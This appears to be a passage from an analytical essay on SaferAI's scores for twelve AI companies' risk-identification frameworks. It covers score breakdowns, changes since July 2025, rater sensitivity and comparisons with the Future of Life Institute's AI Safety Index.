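*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, applies the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks. It uses a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of one event depends on others, and breaks down the increase in expected harm by risk factor.

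In its other reply, SaferAI cites nuclear power, where early estimates of reactor risk were poor, but producing them pushed experts to publish their methods. Outside scrutiny and work with regulators then improved both the estimates and the safety measures. SaferAI also argues that a company which declares its safeguards sufficient has already made a rough estimate of the risk, but one nobody can check. Murray and colleagues add that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, people can find the mistake, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is much harder to prove wrong.

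This is a good argument for publishing estimates of cybercrime, where losses leave a record. It is weaker for a catastrophe that may happen once or never, since there would be no series of results to learn from. Critics of those estimates would have to work mostly from the scenario and the reasoning behind it, so it is more important that companies publish both.

### Publishing without helping attackers

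Meta said it withheld the detailed steps of its scenarios because it wanted to better understand "how to balance transparency and security". The concern is reasonable, because criminals planning the fictional ransom attack could learn where they most need help from the same table that defenders use to choose which step to protect.

SaferAI therefore allows companies to redact dangerous information. Judging by xAI's five steps, a company can describe a pathway publicly in general terms. But redaction makes mistakes harder to find, because the details that would help an attacker are often the ones a critic needs. Outside reviewers can partly make up for this if they see the full model and publish their conclusions.

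Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for defining how they do risk modelling. Security concerns cannot explain this lack of published methods, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that a company uses fault trees or how it interviews its experts.

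## How companies scored and what the scores show

OpenAI scored highest on risk identification, at 32%, and Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored lowest, at 7% each. The median was 16%. These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper by Stelling and colleagues. Identifying known risks makes up 40% of the score, identifying unknown risks 20% and risk modelling 40%.

| Company | Risk identification | Known risks | Unknown risks | Risk modelling |
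|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 63% | 0% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 38% | 0% | 29% |
| Meta | 23% | 18% | 0% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 43% | 0% | 13% |
| xAI | 22% | 25% | 0% | 31% |
| G42 | 17% | 25% | 7% | 15% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 18% | 7% | 14% |
| Magic | 12% | 25% | 0% | 4% |
| Amazon | 11% | 13% | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 0% | 5% |
| Naver | 7% | 13% | 0% | 4% |

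Before rounding, OpenAI's total works out like this:

0.4 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18.4 = 32.4

And this is Meta's:

0.4 × 17.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 40.5 = 23.2

Compared with OpenAI, Meta gained about 9 points from risk modelling but lost 18 on known risks, because it covered few of them in its framework and gave little explanation for omitting the rest.

Stelling and colleagues also calculate a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each criterion. For risk identification, the ceiling is 47%. A company that matched OpenAI on known risks and Meta on modelling would score 41%, even if it did not search for unknown risks at all.

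The ceiling shows only that at least one company has published each commitment. Stelling and colleagues note that companies outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) hold the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria, possibly because they face less pressure to do what they promise. Leaving those companies out would lower the ceiling for risk identification only slightly, to 43%.

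### Scores for unknown risks

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on unknown risks. Amazon got 10%. G42 and NVIDIA got 10% for an internal search, which counts for 70% of the criterion, and nothing for an external one, for a total of 7%. They got this credit even though G42 only suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks and NVIDIA only said it might test for "emerging risks".

In their discussion, Stelling and colleagues say that eight companies scored zero and the rest scored 10%, which does not match their results table. This discrepancy does not change the finding, because no company committed to a search.

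Unknown risks make up 20% of the risk identification score, which is a quarter of the overall rating, so they count for only 5% overall. A company could ignore them and still score 80% on risk identification and 95% overall if it had full marks on everything else. The rating therefore gives companies little reason to improve the part of risk identification that they do worst.

SaferAI gives some credit under risk treatment for spotting new risks after release, but this is worth only another 1.25% of the overall rating. Meta scored 75% there in the results table, largely for the same threat modelling exercises and expert workshops that earned it nothing for seeking unknown risks before release. It's hard to see why SaferAI scores the same activities so differently in the two places.

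### Changes since July 2025

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety more broadly, included SaferAI's July 2025 scores for five companies. Comparing them with the later scores gives some large changes:

| Company | Risk identification, July 2025 | Risk identification, March 2026 | Change in known risks | Change in risk modelling |
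|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% | 30% to 38% | 41% to 29% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% | 30% to 63% | 36% to 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 22% | 18% to 43% | 25% to 13% |
| Meta | 33% | 23% | 13% to 18% | 69% to 41% |
| xAI | 5% | 22% | 13% to 25% | 1% to 31% |

A score can change because the company revised its framework or because SaferAI marked the same text differently. Stelling and colleagues name only two companies that updated their frameworks during the analysis, xAI in August 2025 and Google DeepMind in September.

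OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May. Both were in place before the July round, so the changes in their scores are most likely due to rescoring. Some of the changes were big. OpenAI's score for publishing its risk models fell from 75% to 25%, and its score for justifying exclusions rose from 10% to 50%.

It is harder to tell whether Meta updated its framework. One version is dated 14 July 2025, the same month as the ratings, but Stelling and colleagues do not list Meta among the companies that updated. Meta's score for publishing risk models fell from 90% to 50%.

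Scores for known risks rose at all five companies, and scores for risk modelling fell at all of them except xAI. Stelling and colleagues seem to have marked the first criterion more generously and the second more strictly, though they do not explain the pattern. They also simplified the criterion on unknown risks, from five questions in July to two in the later version. OpenAI got 10% on two of the five July questions, which gave it 3% for the criterion, and got zero under the later version.

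New text in their frameworks may explain some of the gains at xAI and Google DeepMind. xAI's August framework lists five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, which the company defined with outside organisations including SecureBio and RAND. This would fit the rise in xAI's scores for published risk models and outside validation, both from zero to 50%. But the specific revisions that Stelling and colleagues describe at the two companies all lowered scores, in dimensions other than risk identification.

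One of those revisions looks relevant to risk identification. Google DeepMind had written that the safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". The new version says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Google DeepMind's score for using red-teaming results in its risk models fell from 10% to zero at about the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta lost the same 10%, so the revision may not have caused the drop.

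The October 2024 round can't be used to judge progress either, because it used a different scale and different evidence. TIME reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak", and gave xAI a zero. SaferAI's own account, *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, adds that companies fell furthest short on risk tolerance.

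Semafor nevertheless compared the rounds and reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had twice Meta's score in 2024. SaferAI had stopped counting Google DeepMind's research papers and system cards as evidence, which could have reversed the order even if neither company had changed anything.

### Promises and practice

Google DeepMind said the July 2025 ratings did not take all of its safety efforts into account, Semafor reported. This is true, and intentional, because SaferAI does not give credit for work outside a company's framework. Anthropic therefore got no credit for the open-ended red teaming it described in 2022. Anthropic also says in its Transparency Hub that it works to identify "a wide spectrum of potential risks", but that is not part of its framework.

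A company's score may not reflect all of its formal policies. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, but Stelling and colleagues rated only the Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it more comprehensive. A commitment that appeared only in the Frontier Compliance Framework would have earned no credit.

A company's score can also be higher than its conduct warrants. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework had committed the company to share evaluation results. A careful company that writes short policies could get the same score as a careless one that writes good policies.

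SaferAI replies that its criteria cover practices companies should document publicly anyway. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but SaferAI considers that liability part of the accountability frameworks should provide. It concludes that a low-scoring framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

I think this is a good defence of the scores as judgements of documents, especially for unknown risks. A company that looks for unforeseen dangers before each release could say so in one sentence without helping an attacker. If it doesn't, the public has no promise to hold it to. But the nine zeros are not evidence that those nine companies never look for such dangers.

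The scores also don't measure how good a process is. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company could meet their criteria with procedures that are badly designed or too permissive. For example, a company's framework could list every major risk in the literature while the company tested for each of them poorly. Checking this would require internal documents and data on how well the procedures work.

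These limits help explain why other scorecards rank the companies differently. SaferAI gives Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring, and to Google DeepMind's frequent use of words such as "may". Other scorecards also count factors such as safety research and model cards.

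### How much depends on the raters

Small changes in marking can reorder the middle of the table. Before rounding, Meta scored 23.2%, Google DeepMind 22.4% and xAI 22.2%. Raising one company's mark for outside validation of its risk models from 25% to 50% would add two points, more than the one-point gap between Meta and xAI.

A single disputed score could change which company ranks first. Google DeepMind scored 10% on the question about justifying exclusions, which seems inconsistent with its broad coverage, and that question is worth a fifth of the dimension. If the raters had given Google DeepMind 75% on it, the company's total would have been 35%, ahead of OpenAI's 32%. The gap between the leaders and the companies at 7% is much more robust, since closing it would take large changes on several questions.

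Outsiders can find problems like this one only because SaferAI publishes its reasoning. SaferAI's reviewers settled most of their disagreements, but they started from one researcher's scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if two people had scored the frameworks separately.

G42's scores raise a different problem because SaferAI helped write the framework it was rating. G42 came third overall, with 24%, but sixth on risk identification, with 17%. It shared the top score for outside validation, 50%, and was one of three companies to score above 10% for justifying exclusions. Without any credit for outside validation, its risk identification score would fall to 13%.

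G42's score could have benefited even if the raters didn't favour the company, because people who know the criteria can help write a framework that meets them, and a fair rater would then have to score it well. Although SaferAI's involvement was disclosed, it would have been better for somebody outside SaferAI to score that framework.

### The Future of Life Institute's own reading

After the July round, the Future of Life Institute did its own comparison of five frameworks. It kept SaferAI's three headings but described its findings in words rather than percentages, and it compared the frameworks with the requirements of the EU's code of practice.

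It gave more credit than SaferAI did on unknown risks, quoting Google DeepMind's commitment to "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains" that could lead to severe harm. SaferAI's scale gives 10% for a bare acknowledgement, and this commitment is at least an acknowledgement, so Google DeepMind's zero seems too low. Correcting it would add only 1.4 points but would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

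The Institute also credits OpenAI with red teaming and bug bounties (rewards for people who report security flaws) that look for unknown vulnerabilities in its corporate, research and product systems. SaferAI's zero is more convincing here, because finding a flaw in a company's servers does not reveal a new way for a model to cause harm.

They also disagree about xAI. Stelling and colleagues count xAI's five steps as a risk model, but the Institute describes them as points at which xAI restricts its models from giving substantial help, and notes that xAI does not combine them into specific scenarios. On the Institute's reading, the 50% xAI received for publishing risk models is generous.

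The Future of Life Institute's letter grades are less useful for checking SaferAI's scores because they cover much more than risk identification. The winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. Meta ranked sixth of eight companies in the index but third of twelve on SaferAI's risk identification scores.

By the July 2026 edition, Meta had risen to fourth, xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh with a failing grade, and Anthropic was still first with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more capable.

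### Frameworks issued since the scoring

Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after SaferAI's assessment period had closed. Stelling and colleagues did not score it, so Anthropic's 26% applies to an earlier version. They note that the new version dropped Anthropic's commitments to pause unilaterally, and that the company explained its reasons at length. This change does not directly affect risk identification, because it concerns what Anthropic does about a risk after finding it.

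Anthropic has also published a long risk report that discusses its model Claude Opus 4.6 and includes an appendix on its criteria for threat models. Such material is relevant to risk modelling, but SaferAI's rule excludes it because it is outside the framework. If a framework required regular reports of this kind, raters would have to decide how much of their content to count.

The other leading companies' scores also apply to specific versions of their frameworks: OpenAI's from April 2025, xAI's from August 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. A revision can add a risk domain or remove a promise to look for new ones, as OpenAI's did, so these scores should not be applied to a later version until someone has scored it.
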